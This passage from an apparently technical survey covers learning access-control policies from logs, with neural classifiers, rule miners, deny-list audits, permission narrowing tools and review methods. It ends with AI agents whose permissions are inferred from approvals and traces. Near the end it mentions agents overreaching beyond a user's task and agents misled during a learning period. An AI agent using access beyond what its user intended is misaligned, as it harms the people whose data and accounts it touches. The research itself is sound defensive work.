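Changing one grant is also harder in a neural network. An administrator can delete an entry from a table or add a condition to a rule. A network stores its policy across all its weights, so the organization has to retrain it, which takes a lot of computation, or fine-tune it on the new decision. Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses things it learned earlier. In a simulation described in *Machine Learning in Access Control*, neural networks adapted to such changes better than random forests did.

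Martínez Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen (2025), in *Certified unlearning for a trustworthy machine learning-based access control administration*, propose machine unlearning, which changes a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. They report that, on real data, this works for reversing earlier policy decisions. But a model can unlearn an example and still grant the same access. If the clinic's classifier unlearned Dev's chart request, it might still let Dev read charts because other former nurses in billing do.

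The third loss is the ability to check a property over all possible requests. Programs called policy analyzers do this for written rules by turning the rules and the property into a logical formula. To check that only the senior clerk can approve refunds under the clinic's mined policy, an analyzer would ask:

Does the policy allow any request in which someone other than the senior clerk approves a refund?

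A solver then either finds such a request or proves that none exists. Here it would find a billing clerk who is not the senior one, even if Dev had left, because it searches attribute values rather than current employees.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati trace this kind of analysis back two decades. Margrave analyzes policies in the XACML language and can work out what a policy change would affect. Zelkova translates Amazon Web Services policies into formulas and determines whether one policy is more permissive than another. The tools for the Cedar policy language include a compiler that produces such formulas. An analyzer checks only the properties that somebody thinks to specify, so it can miss a wrong grant that no property covers.

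A program can partly check a neural network. With 4,500 users and 4,500 resources, it could run the network on all 20 million pairs and list every grant. The list would not cover users or resources added later, which may have new combinations of values. In the invented organizations, each column had between 6 and 20 possible values, so 16 columns allow at least 2.8 trillion combinations.

### Explanations and extracted rules

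Researchers have two main replies to the complaint that nobody can read a neural network. One is to explain its individual decisions. Nobi and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which moves the input step by step from a neutral starting point to the actual request and credits each column with its share of the change in the output. For one granted request, one column about the user and one about the resource received the most credit.

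To test how useful such scores are, they took 4,581 refused requests and replaced the columns one at a time, in order of overall influence, with the values from a request that the network had granted. The network allowed about 5% of the requests after one replacement, about a third after two, and later more than half. But the sixth replacement, which made the requests still more like the granted one, lowered the share to below 40%. The scores rank the columns by importance, but an administrator cannot work out from them which combinations of values give access.

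The other reply is to extract rules through distillation, in which a simpler model learns to imitate a more complex one. Nobi and colleagues trained a decision tree, at most eight levels deep, on the network's probabilities instead of the original decisions. Each path through the tree is a rule. The rule for their example request first requires a column's value to be greater than 31 and less than 63. Those numbers are codes for categories, so the range has no meaning, and a manager would learn little from it. Real column names would make the rules clearer, but the researchers call the tree approximate and recommend a deeper one for more precise rules. Those rules would also be harder to read.

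An organization can enforce either the tree or the network. If it enforces the tree, it has a mined policy that it can analyze like any other. If it enforces the network, the tree is only a description, and a reviewer reading the tree would not see the requests on which the two differ. PAMMELA, a method from 2021, takes the first approach. It trains a classifier on existing rules, runs it on further requests, and writes new rules from its decisions.

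Summaries of written policies avoid this problem because they can be checked against something exact. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that computes an exact expression for the resources a policy allows and has a language model simplify it. The tool measures how similar the simplified version is to the exact expression and shows it only if the similarity is high enough. There is no such check when a language model justifies its own access decisions, as in *LLMAC*, and it can give a plausible justification for a wrong decision.

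*Machine Learning in Access Control* reports that small changes to a classifier's input can also cause wrong decisions, though limits on which data a person can alter reduce the problem somewhat. Balogun and colleagues found weaknesses across the models they tested and called for stronger defenses. Rules depend on correct data too, but an administrator can see which attributes a rule uses and protect those, whereas a neural network may rely on any column it receives.

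### Checking a fixed list of prohibitions

Nobi and colleagues suggest running a network alongside a conventional policy, for example to monitor it, rather than replacing rules immediately. They note that if the two disagree and the organization follows the conventional policy, it can use that decision to fine-tune the network. Other designs give the learner more authority. In the hybrid that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati audited in October 2026, mined rules decide a request when they agree, a learner decides the rest, and a fixed list of prohibitions overrides both.

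A small trusted program enforces the deny list by refusing every request on it, whatever the learner's answer, and does not change any other decision. As long as the program receives correct data, even a learner controlled by an attacker cannot grant anything on the list. But the program cannot detect mistakes in the list, which someone usually writes from the policy's documentation.

Suppose the billing chapter of the clinic's manual contains the sentence "Only billing staff may read invoices", and a later chapter lets the head nurse read them too. Copying the first sentence into the deny list would lock the head nurse out. The word "only" applied just to the billing chapter, but the policy allows a request if any of its rules does. A deny clause is therefore *sound* if no rule in the policy allows any request that the clause matches.

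Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested this on the five policies in *ABAC Lab*, which have prose descriptions and formal rules. One of the researchers and three language models wrote deny clauses from the prose without seeing the rules. A program then compared each clause with every possible request, up to 794,250 per policy. The table covers clauses from sentences that state a restriction, with words such as "only" or "except". The last two columns give the share of all legitimate requests that each writer's complete list of deny clauses would block.

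| Writer | Unsound clauses | Legitimate requests blocked, document policy | Legitimate requests blocked, workforce policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 16 of 23 (0.70) | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 (0.50) | 16% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 (0.58) | 27% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 (0.66) | 70% | 78% |

The unsound clauses that the program could trace to a source rule had 137,454 counterexamples, which are legitimate requests that a clause would block. In 97% of them, the rule that allowed the request was not the clause's source, and in 86% it appeared only in other subsections. For example, one sentence reserved a bank's invoices for its sales department, but a later rule let the bank's auditors read them. All four writers turned that sentence into an unsound clause.

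Limiting a clause to the company named in its section heading fixed just 11 of 79 unsound clauses, because the word "only" usually applied to a smaller subsection that no attribute identified. Twelve of the language models' 113 clauses had the opposite fault: they matched no request, so they blocked nothing. For example, one sentence restricted registered private recipients, but every private recipient in the data was unregistered.

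The rates come from only two policies, because the prose of the other three contains no restrictions. They are not an estimate of how often professional administrators make this mistake. The mechanism is still convincing, because for 15 of the sentences, every writer who used the sentence wrote an unsound clause.

The check takes little computing time. An old laptop built the table of 600,000 requests for the document policy in under half a second and checked 55 clauses in about a tenth of a second. Testing only a sample would not be enough, because if 400 of the 600,000 requests are counterexamples, a random sample of 1,000 misses them all about half the time.

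The audit treats the formal rules as the intended policy. That is reasonable for published test policies, but an organization that has mined its rules has no formal statement of its intended policy to check against. Suppose the clinic's manual reserves refunds for the senior clerk, and someone copies this into the deny list. The mined policy lets all billing staff approve refunds, so the check would count Dev's access as a counterexample and reject the one clause that would have stopped him. Outside a test, a counterexample shows only that the documentation and the rules disagree, and a person has to find out which is wrong.

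### Opposite verdicts on rules and learners

The hybrid also needs both allow and deny rules, which together must leave some requests unanswered, but ranking rules in the usual way leaves only one type. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati instead alternated between the best allow rules and the best deny rules, which kept both types in all 12 of their test cases.

They also found that a strict quality threshold can remove correct rules. If 15% of the decisions in a log are wrong at random, even a perfect rule agrees with only about 85% of the entries it covers. A miner that requires 90% agreement has a 19% chance of keeping such a rule if it covers 36 log entries, 2.5% if it covers 200, and about two in a million if it covers 1,000. Collecting more data therefore makes the problem worse. This effect is weaker when errors cluster by user, and more correct rules survive.

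Once the hybrid has its rules, the question is whether to let them answer instead of the learner. The effect on the error rate is simple to calculate:

change in error rate = share of requests the rules answer × (error rate of the rules − error rate of the learner on those requests)

This has to be done twice, once for wrong grants and once for wrong denials, and the two results can conflict. The table shows three of the five ways of selecting rules the researchers tried on the document policy. They trained the learner, a set of decision trees, on 12,000 requests with 15% of the decisions deliberately flipped.

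| Selected rules | Wrong denials: rules | Wrong denials: learner | Wrong grants: rules | Wrong grants: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most supported (all deny) | 100% | 5.8% | 0% | 30.3% |
| Highest lift (all allow) | 0% | 4.8% | 100% | 71.5% |
| Alternating allow and deny | 1.1% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 24.0% |

The learner's figures differ between rows because each set of rules covers different requests. Rules that refuse everything never make a wrong grant, so they would rank above the learner if a study measured only wrong grants, and rules that allow everything would rank above it if a study measured only wrong denials. The two measures gave opposite results for four of the five selections on this policy and for all five on the workforce policy.

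For the document policy, alternating selection made fewer errors of both kinds than the learner. This held when between 2% and 15% of the training decisions were wrong, but for only one of four ways of setting up the learner. After the researchers tuned its threshold, the learner made fewer wrong grants than the rules. Whether the rules are better then depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

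The researchers also measured complete systems. The unchecked deny list contains every clause the first writer proposed, and the checked list contains only the sound ones. The strict cut-off allows a request only if the learner scores it higher than about 99% of a separate sample of forbidden requests.

| System | Document policy: wrong grants | Document policy: wrong denials | Workforce policy: wrong grants | Workforce policy: wrong denials |
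|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 30.3% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| Learner, checked deny list | 28.4% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 3.1% |
| Learner, unchecked deny list | 8.0% | 53.8% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| Rules, learner, checked deny list | 27.1% | 3.3% | 15.5% | 4.6% |
| Learner, strict cut-off | 1.0% | 69.5% | 1.0% | 22.1% |

Judged only by wrong grants, the unchecked list is better than the checked one for both policies, but it blocks more than half of all legitimate requests. The checked list does not block legitimate requests on that scale, but it prevents few wrong grants because it covers only 4.2% of the possible requests under the document policy and 15.7% under the workforce policy.

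A low rate of wrong grants can still mean many of them when most possible requests are forbidden. The document policy allows 32,961 of 600,000 possible requests. If each possible request came in once, the learner alone would make about 172,000 wrong grants and 31,000 correct ones. With the strict cut-off, it would make about 5,700 wrong grants and 10,000 correct ones. People don't make most of the requests they could, so a smaller share of grants would be wrong in daily use, but an intruder who took over an account could try everything. The cut-off also needs a sample of requests known to be forbidden, and most access logs contain few of those.

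### Who finds each error

A mined rule that grants too much access usually does so for a whole group, so one mistaken rule can expose thousands of files. But a reviewer can question the rule, and an analyzer can list every request it allows. Miners for sparse logs also err heavily toward refusing access, as Rhapsody did in the comparison with neural networks, and people tend to report those errors.

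A classifier's wrong grants can be scattered over unrelated users and resources. Nobody complains about them, and no written rule describes them. An administrator could print everything the classifier allows each employee, but the result would be an access matrix again, and the administrator would have to judge its entries one at a time.

A mistake in the deny list causes a refusal, so the employee notices. But the administrator may suspect the learner, because the refusal looks like one from a learner that denies too many requests. Retraining the learner won't help, since the list overrides it. Logging which component made each decision would show the administrator where the mistake is, with little overhead.

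For most organizations, this favors using written rules to decide access and a classifier for supporting tasks such as proposing rules or flagging unusual requests. A person then sees the classifier's mistakes before they lead to access. Letting a classifier decide makes the most sense where a wrong grant does little harm and the permissions depend on too many details for anyone to write down.

A classifier can also refer doubtful cases to a person. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tried this on an invented policy for critical resources. A learner that answered only when it was at least 70% confident wrongly granted 0.4% of the forbidden requests and wrongly refused 1.6% of the legitimate ones, but it referred 30% of the legitimate requests to a person. The hybrid with a deny list referred no requests, but it wrongly granted 1.6% of the forbidden ones and wrongly refused 7.7% of the legitimate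 ones. They calculated that some form of referral is better if the burden of asking a person is less than about a fifth of the burden of a wrong denial. They had no data on the actual burden of asking, which depends on how quickly and carefully the person responds.

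## Human review and gradual tightening in deployed systems

The clinic could use its log in two ways. It could start from an empty policy and grant whatever the log supports, as most miners do, or it could keep the policy it already enforces and remove what the log doesn't support. The second approach limits the damage a mistake can do. Let P be the permissions in the existing policy, L the allowed requests in the log and M the new policy. Narrowing guarantees that:

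L ⊆ M ⊆ P

Every wrong grant in M was therefore already in P. Any new mistakes are wrong denials, which people tend to report.

On the clinic's first matrix, narrowing would withdraw Carla's unused access to charts and change nothing else. Two mistakes would remain. Dev would keep his access to charts because he used it once, and Ben would still lack access because narrowing never adds a permission. The mined policy also made two mistakes, but one of them gave Dev permission to approve refunds, which he had never had.

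The limit M ⊆ P excludes only permissions that the existing policy P already denies. The software company that Sanders and Yue studied had a policy that allowed everything, so the limit rules nothing out there.

### A policy for teaching assistants

IAM-PolicyRefiner, the Amazon tool that D'Antoni and colleagues describe, narrows policies in this way. In their example, an instructor named Emma stores student submissions and graded copies on Amazon's servers. She doesn't yet know which folders or network addresses her assistants will use, so she writes four broad policy statements. A mock run of the course then produces ten requests.

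| Purpose | Emma's original statement | Logged requests | Refined statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files | any folder of the class | 2, in `fall/sub/h1` and `fall/grade/t2` | folders under `fall/` |
| Download | any operation starting with "Get", on any file of the class | 3 plain downloads, from `fall/sub` and `fall/grade` | plain downloads from `fall/` |
| Upload | any operation starting with "Put", on any file of the class | 2 plain uploads, both to `fall/grade` | plain uploads to `fall/grade/` |
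| Use encryption keys | any operation, with any key, from any address | 3, all with the same key | encrypt and decrypt with that key, from addresses starting with 10.226 |

Emma wanted to stop assistants from accidentally overwriting submissions, and the refined policy does this by limiting uploads to the folder for graded work. It also removes the power to change who may access a file, which is included in the operations starting with "Put" and which she probably never thought about.

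She also wanted to keep assistants from accessing submissions assigned to other groups. The refined policy still lets an assistant download every submission of the term, because the ten requests were for files in several groups' folders, and the narrowest folder that contains them all is `fall/`.

### Finding the tightest readable policy

A policy that listed the ten requests one by one would be even tighter, but it would refuse any student who submitted a file with a new name. IAM-PolicyRefiner avoids this by searching only among small modifications of the original policy. These keep the same statements and fields, and can only narrow the values in statements that allow access.

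D'Antoni and colleagues order these modifications by how much they allow. They design the set so that any two policies in it have a single tightest policy that allows everything either of them allows, which makes it a join-semilattice. A set that allowed wildcards at either end of a pattern would lack this property. If the log contained the values "aa" and "aaa", both `aa*` and `*aa` would fit, and neither is tighter than the other. Allowing wildcards only at the end of a pattern avoids this problem.

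For the upload statement, the tool works like this:

1. Match each logged request to the first statement that allows it. Two requests match the upload statement.
2. For each request, write the narrowest version of the statement that allows it. One version names `fall/grade/h1/luke.doc` and the other `fall/grade/t1/jane.doc`.
3. Combine the versions into the tightest one that covers both, by keeping the part of the names that they share. This gives `fall/grade/*`.

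The tool removes any statement that no request matches. The order of the requests doesn't affect the result, so many processors can share the work.

Any narrowing guarantees L ⊆ M and M ⊆ P. The tool also guarantees that no other policy in the set meets both conditions while allowing less. This third guarantee holds only if no request matches more than one allow statement, and two of the 11 roles in the evaluation did not meet that condition. The tool does not change some parts of a policy, including deny statements and negated conditions.

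The guarantees relate the new policy to the old one and to the log, but not to what Emma wants. They depend on the assumption that nobody misused access during the mock run.

### Eleven roles over three months

D'Antoni and colleagues tested the tool on 11 roles from four Amazon accounts that coworkers volunteered. An Amazon role is an identity that a person or program takes on for a task. Each role had between 65,000 and 322,000 requests from three consecutive months of 2023.

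With 96 processors, the tool took under 5 seconds per policy. It cut the number of allowed operations by 76% on average, and by at least half for every role. The largest cut was 99%, from 235 operations to two. One role's policy went from 76 statements to 12. These figures show that the original policies allowed far more than the roles used, but they don't show whether the remaining access was proper, since nobody had written down what each role should be able to do.

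The researchers also checked whether the policies were too tight. They refined each policy using only the first part of its log and counted how many requests the result would allow:

- With the first 5% of the log, the policies of six roles allowed every request.
- With the first 10%, one role's policy allowed only 62% of requests.
- With the first 50%, all 11 policies allowed every request.

The early failures happened because some roles began by creating storage or writing data, and later deleted it or moved it elsewhere, so their first requests differed from their later ones. An organization that tightens a policy in the first days of a new application would probably break the application.

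D'Antoni and colleagues conclude that policies refined from more than two months of requests generalize well. This is convincing for work that repeats within three months, but the test can't show what happens to rarer tasks, because the requests used to check the policies came from the same three-month period.

Tightening can also start from unused permissions. A second version of the tool takes a list of operations unused for 180 days and adds a deny statement that covers them. In its first trial, the statement denied everything for all six roles, because the unused operations belonged to different Amazon services and the only pattern that covered them all was a bare wildcard. Generalization had kept Emma's policy usable, but in a deny statement it also blocked operations that should have stayed allowed. After the researchers switched to explicit lists of operations, the tool removed 57%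 of the allowed operations on average.

### Tasks that fall outside the window

The period that the log covers is the observation window. In the general description of IAM-PolicyRefiner, the example is 90 days. If a task recurs at a fixed interval and the window starts at a random moment, the chance that the log contains the task is the length of the window divided by the interval, up to a maximum of 1:

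| How often the task occurs | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 33% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Every year | 8% | 25% | 49% | 100% |
| Every five years | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

A 90-day window would almost certainly have included Ana's quarterly check of an invoice. It would miss three out of four annual tasks, such as closing the accounts, and nearly all emergencies. Emma's policy has the same weakness. In the mock run, the assistants requested only files and folders under `fall/`, so if she stores the next term's work in `spring/`, the assistants won't be able to open it.

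A longer window captures more of these tasks but also more old mistakes. A full year of logs would include what people did in jobs they have since left. Collecting them would also delay the tightening by a year, leaving surplus permissions in force until then.

However long the log window is, it may not include an emergency, so somebody has to decide which permissions emergencies require without evidence from the log. Before removing a permission, an administrator can ask the resource's owner whether an annual or emergency task depends on it. This is manageable when the tool produces a short list of changes to a familiar policy, as IAM-PolicyRefiner does. The administrator can also start with permissions whose misuse would do serious harm and whose removal would be a nuisance at most.

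### Tools that turn log entries into rules

System administrators have had simpler tools of this kind for many years. SELinux, a security system for Linux, labels programs and files and refuses access unless a rule allows it between their labels. Its companion program audit2allow reads the refused accesses in the log and writes rules that would have allowed them. Each new rule widens the policy, whereas IAM-PolicyRefiner narrows it.

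When an administrator moves a web page from a home directory into the web server's folder, the page can keep its home-directory label, and SELinux then refuses to let the web server read it. A rule from audit2allow would fix the page, but it would also let the web server read every other file with that label, including private files still in people's home directories. The right repair is to correct the label on that one file. Red Hat's *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux* tells administrators to check labels before turning to audit2allow. It adds that an application requesting major privileges may be compromised, in which case the refusal was correct and the new rule would help the intruder.

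The tool's manual page, NSA's *audit2allow(1)*, cautions against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" that the tool recommends. An older guide, CentOS's *Minor Customizations of the Existing Policy*, gives the example of an application that tries to read and write `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Linux system's user accounts. audit2allow would write a rule to permit this, but the guide notes that generating a rule "does not make it a good or secure rule".

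AppArmor, another Linux security system, gives each program a profile of the files and other resources it may use. To build a profile, an administrator puts it in complain mode, also called learning mode, in which AppArmor allows but logs accesses that the profile doesn't cover. SUSE's *Building profiles from the command line* describes the procedure. The administrator runs the program and tries as many of its functions as possible, which can take days or weeks for a server, then uses a tool to go through the log and decide how to handle each access. The administrator repeats both steps until few new entries appear, reviews the profile, and turns on enforcement.

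This keeps a person in the process, but they have to answer many small questions. When one program starts another, the choices include giving the second program the same restrictions, giving it its own profile, blocking it, or letting it run unconfined. Each takes a single keystroke, and a tired administrator could easily choose whichever one stops the error messages.

The AppArmor manual states that complain mode provides only auditing, not security, and should not be used in a hostile environment, because bad behavior may be logged and then added to the profile as if the application needed it. Learning on a test machine avoids this risk, but the profile then covers only the functions that someone thought to test.

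### Predicting missing permissions and asking a person

Narrowing permissions can't help Ben, whose account lacked one he needed. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011), in *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems*, looked for such gaps in a log and asked a person to fill them before anyone was refused access. Their system controlled 25 doors, which 29 people opened with their smartphones. The owner of an office could grant access by phone, so users could fix a missing permission on the spot if they reached the right person.

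The log of 10,911 attempts includes 212 cases in which the user had to wait for somebody to change the policy. The median delay was 98 seconds, but 39 cases took more than 10 minutes and 21 took more than an hour.

The method looks for rules such as "people who open this shared office also open the lab". If most people who open the office follow the rule, the rest may lack a permission they should have. For example, if a new student has used the office but not yet the lab, the system would ask a professor whether to let the student into the lab.

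Some patterns are misleading. For example, people who use an outer door may often visit a professor's office next to it, and a rule based on this would have the system ask the professor to admit everyone who uses the door. Bauer and colleagues therefore keep a score for each pair of resources, raising it after a correct prediction and lowering it after a wrong one. When a rule's total score falls too low, the system stops asking questions based on that rule.

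The system also has to choose whom to ask. It lists people who have granted access to the same door, or granted the same user access to other doors, starting with those who have done so most often. It then adds people who have used the door themselves, since they may be able to pass on their access. When the system asked up to two people from this list, about 92% of the correct predictions led to a repair.

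Bauer and colleagues had something that the public data sets for policy mining lack, a statement of the intended policy for real users. They asked everyone who managed a door to mark the people they would be willing to admit. Measured against these answers and the log, the method had these results:

- It predicted 58% of the permissions that the owners intended but had not yet set up.
- It reduced the number of costly delays by 43%.
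- It left the total time that people spent on the system about the same, because answering a question took a median of 23 seconds and saved somebody else a longer wait.
- It made three quarters of its correct predictions more than a day before the user tried the door.

These numbers come from a simulation that replayed the log and used the questionnaire as the standard for what the owners wanted. The study therefore doesn't measure how often a busy owner would agree to a suggestion just because the system had made it. It also covers a small group of colleagues who shared rooms. The method needs this kind of overlap in what people use, so it could not have flagged Ben on his first day, before he had used anything that the other nurses use.

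### Learning the policy from the application

A log shows only the requests that people made. For a web application, a researcher can make the missing requests deliberately. Iyer and Masoumzadeh (2023), in *Towards Automated Learning of Access Control Policies Enforced by Web Applications*, automated the actions of different users on two applications and compared what each user could see. From this they inferred rules such as "users can see their own posts and their friends' posts", and narrower ones, such as "only the owner can see a post's location".

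The hard part is recognizing when two users' pages show the same item. The method matches items by properties unique to each one, and it failed when, for example, a page displayed a date as "2 days ago". It recovered most of the rules about single details in both applications. It also found rules about data that is in the page's code but never shown on screen, such as a post's internal number.

In *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications*, Zhang, Bali and colleagues (2026) derive policies from an application's code. They argue that probing an application from outside cannot effectively recover the conditions under which it reads its database. Their tool, Ote, runs the application on made-up data and records each database query along with every test the program made before it. A solver then finds an input that would change the result of one of those tests, and Ote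 runs the program again on that input. After thousands of such runs, Ote merges the records into a list of statements about which data a user may read. For a page that displays grades, one statement might be that an instructor can read all grades in their own course.

This approach has no observation window, so if the code for an annual report exists, Ote can find the access the report needs even if nobody has run it for months. But it works only where the program contains the policy, and the code contains the developers' mistakes as well as their intentions.

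Zhang and colleagues tried Ote on three applications that have real users. Extraction took between one and five hours for each and produced 24, 134 and 144 statements. The researchers had written policies by hand for two of the applications a few years earlier, and comparing them with the extracted policies exposed errors in both handwritten ones. Their handwritten policy for Autolab, a site for managing coursework, let course assistants read five kinds of records in disabled courses, although the application allows only instructors to do so. It also left out instructors' access to some attachments.

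When the researchers read the extracted policy for Autolab, they noticed that no statement about submissions checked whether an assignment was an exam, although students are not supposed to download their old exam submissions. The code contained the check, and it looked correct. But years earlier, while adapting the application for their research, they had entered a wrong column name in another file, which silently disabled the check. A log from the faulty application would have shown students successfully downloading their old exam submissions, and a miner would probably have turned that into a rule allowing it.

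Ote can miss queries or conditions, and it handles only reads. It uses a language model to skip code that doesn't affect data access, and the researchers checked each of the more than 600 skips. They also had to supply facts about the database by hand.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

The people who found the fault in Autolab had studied the application for years and knew that exams should be treated specially. A department head who receives a mined policy usually knows the work well but can't read formal rules. Kumar and colleagues built LANTERN for such readers. It uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite the mined rules as a report in business language.

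To test the reports, the researchers gave another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both the formal rules and the reports, and asked how accurately the reports captured each rule. Average scores for the five policies, which had 3 to 29 rules each, ranged from 90% to 99.8%. The shortest policy scored lowest, and its report had wrongly merged two overlapping rules. The rules came from artificial, error-free logs.

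This measures whether the report matches the rules. A manager needs to notice when a rule is wrong, and a report that matches the rules perfectly can still fail to help with that. No managers took part. The test also scored the report rule by rule, so it may not have penalized sentences that match no rule.

The report's format could even make errors harder to see. The researchers' prompt requires headings such as "Principle of Least Privilege" and a conclusion that emphasizes how the policy protects assets and supports the business. It would require the same conclusion if the policy let every billing clerk approve refunds. The prompt also requires rules inferred from past behavior to be described as "organizational policies", which suggests that somebody has already approved them.

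Zhang and colleagues also worry that reviewers may accept a plausible-looking policy from their own tool without enough scrutiny, an effect known as automation bias. They leave studying this effect to future work, so their success with Autolab is evidence that expert review can find serious errors, but not that it usually does.

Reviewers would probably do better with a list of the policy's consequences than with a summary. For the clinic, the list could include "Dev will be able to approve refunds, which he can't do now" and "Ana will lose access to invoices, which she used once". A manager can judge each line, and the list covers removals as well as additions. It can get long when rules change access for hundreds of people, and grouping the lines to shorten it again hides some of the odd cases. An organization can also test its reviewers by planting a few wrong rules in the policy and counting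 how many they find.

### What happens to the next log

Once an organization enforces a mined policy, that policy determines which requests succeed, and so what the next log contains. In the clinic's first log, nothing supported letting Dev approve refunds and one request supported letting Ana open invoices, but the miner mistakenly allowed Dev and excluded Ana. Suppose the clinic enforces this policy for a quarter and then mines again. Dev approves a few refunds while Carla is away, and the system refuses Ana when she tries to open an invoice at the end of the quarter. The second log contains several allowed requests that support Dev's access and a refusal that counts against Ana's, so it reinforces both mistakes.

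Under repeated narrowing, each new policy allows at most what the previous one allowed, so permissions can only disappear unless someone restores them. If the clinic narrows its policy every 90 days using the last 90 days of requests, the permission for an annual task can't survive two rounds, because no two consecutive windows both contain the task. The policy also loses permissions for more regular tasks. If each needed permission has a 95% chance of appearing in any one window, independently of the other windows, only 0.95⁸ = 66% of them remain after two years.

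Bauer and colleagues' predictions can restore some of the access that narrowing a policy removes, because they lead the system to ask someone who can then grant it. But the predictions also rely on what people have used. If the policy shuts out everyone who needs a resource, there is no pattern of use to suggest that anyone should have it.

An organization can weaken the loop by recording why each request succeeded or failed. If a person has confirmed a permission, the next round of mining should keep it even if nobody has used it lately. If only an unreviewed mined rule allowed a request, that request shouldn't count as support for the rule. When an administrator overturns a refusal, the log entry should change to allowed, so that Ana's complaint corrects the data as well as her account.

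The organization can also keep enforcing the old policy for a while and only log the requests the new one would have refused. Emma could do this for the first weeks of the term, and the logged requests would show her which permissions the mock run had missed. The assistants would keep the access they had before, so the drawback is a delay in removing the permissions they don't need. The trial also covers a limited period, so it will probably also miss a task that happens once a year.

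## AI agents that learn permissions from behavior and approvals

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email program, a file store or a payment service. It usually works through a person's own accounts. If Carla uses an agent, the clinic's access system treats the agent's requests as hers and lets it do everything she may do. But she wants it to do less than that. When she asks it to send one refund letter, it has no reason to read the rest of her mail.

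According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), current systems set this narrower limit in three ways. The user approves each action, another model reviews the actions, or the user sets rules beforehand. Approving every action takes effort, a model's reviews are hard to inspect, and rules written early may not fit later cases. Researchers have therefore begun to infer the limits from people's past approvals and records of agents' actions, much as policy miners infer rules from access logs.

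### Predicting what a person would approve

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which data people would let an agent share with which tool. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions on subjects such as travel, health and finance. Each question described a task, for example retrieving last year's tax filing, and named the data a tool requested. The person could choose to always share, share this once, refuse this once or always refuse.

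The researchers had listed which data each task needed, and five of the 20 questions also asked for something unnecessary. Measured against that list, only 3% of participants never shared too much, and 9% never withheld something necessary. Nobody got every answer right. Several factors affected the answers:

- *Subject.* People chose "always share" for 56% of the requests about entertainment but 22% of those about finance.
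- *Tool.* For travel tasks, they chose it 44% of the time for a calendar and 18% for a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans.
- *Belief that the task needs the data.* When people mistook unnecessary data for necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they recognized it as unnecessary, they still shared it 38% of the time.
- *The agent's mistakes.* The share of people who never chose "refuse always" fell from 32% to 21% when the agent asked for unnecessary data as well.
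- *The person.* Older participants chose "always share" less often, and people who used AI more chose it more often. Men and women hardly differed.

Individuals were fairly consistent. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and about as many did so for smart-home devices. In shopping, finance and travel, 32% to 44% did.

The prediction model combines two methods. The first, collaborative filtering, uses a table with a row for each person and a column for each data request. Most cells are empty, as in an access matrix, and the method predicts the missing answers from those of similar people. The second gives a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, a description of the person and their earlier decisions and asks it to predict the next one. The combined version adds the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering to the language model's prompt.

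Wu and colleagues tested the model only on firm answers, "always share" and "refuse always". They had 7,563 such answers from 181 people, of which 5,244 allowed sharing. The first row of the table is a simple baseline calculated from those counts.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Wrong grants, as a share of refusals | Wrong denials, as a share of permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
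| Model without the person's earlier decisions | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| Model with decisions on 1–4 earlier questions | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| Model with decisions on 4–16 earlier questions | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The full model's two error rates are almost equal, but people allowed sharing more than twice as often as they refused it, so the model made about 350 wrong grants and 780 wrong denials. People had refused in about 7% of the cases where the model decided to share.

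The model also gives a confidence score for each prediction. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the other three quarters. The model tended to deny access to sensitive data, including 88% of the payment details that people were willing to share. It made wrong grants most often on social subjects, where it allowed 23% of what people had refused.

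These figures cover the easier part of the problem. Fewer than half of the answers were firm, and the test left out the cases in which people wanted to decide each time. The test also scores the model against people's answers, and people overshare. A model that predicted every participant perfectly would still share data the task didn't need, just as a policy that copies the log perfectly repeats the log's mistakes.

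### Learning rules from an agent's traces

Other systems learn written rules, which a person can inspect. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to log mining. It records the agent's tool calls during a trial period in which users give the agent ordinary tasks. It then writes a policy for each tool, for example that the agent may send email only to addresses at the company. It also allows one tool to follow another only if that sequence occurred during the trial. Like AppArmor's learning mode, the method assumes that nobody misled the agent while it was learning. An administrator can set a frequency threshold to drop rare inputs, but this would also drop legitimate ones.

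Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, let the rules keep changing after deployment. They cite Xu and Stoller's log miner and the work on Rhapsody as predecessors, but their system learns from a continuing stream of actions instead of a fixed log. It works as follows:

1. *Describe the action.* A language model converts each action into a record with eight fields, including the data, the recipient and the tool. The values come from a fixed vocabulary.
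2. *Apply the rules.* A rule might refuse any action that sends confidential data to an outside recipient. If no rule matches, the system can ask a language model to decide.
3. *Collect feedback.* After each batch, the system learns whether some of the actions should have been allowed.
4. *Propose changes.* Another language model adds, deletes, rewrites, splits or merges rules to fix the mistakes.
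5. *Verify them.* An ordinary program rejects the change if a rule is malformed or if an allow rule and a refuse rule could ever match the same record.
6. *Replay past cases.* The program runs each candidate policy on earlier actions and measures how many mistakes it fixes and how many correct decisions it spoils. From up to 30 candidates, it picks the one whose weaker result is best.
7. *Wait for evidence.* A new rule takes effect only after enough past or new cases support it. It needs 13 supporting cases if none contradict it, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do.

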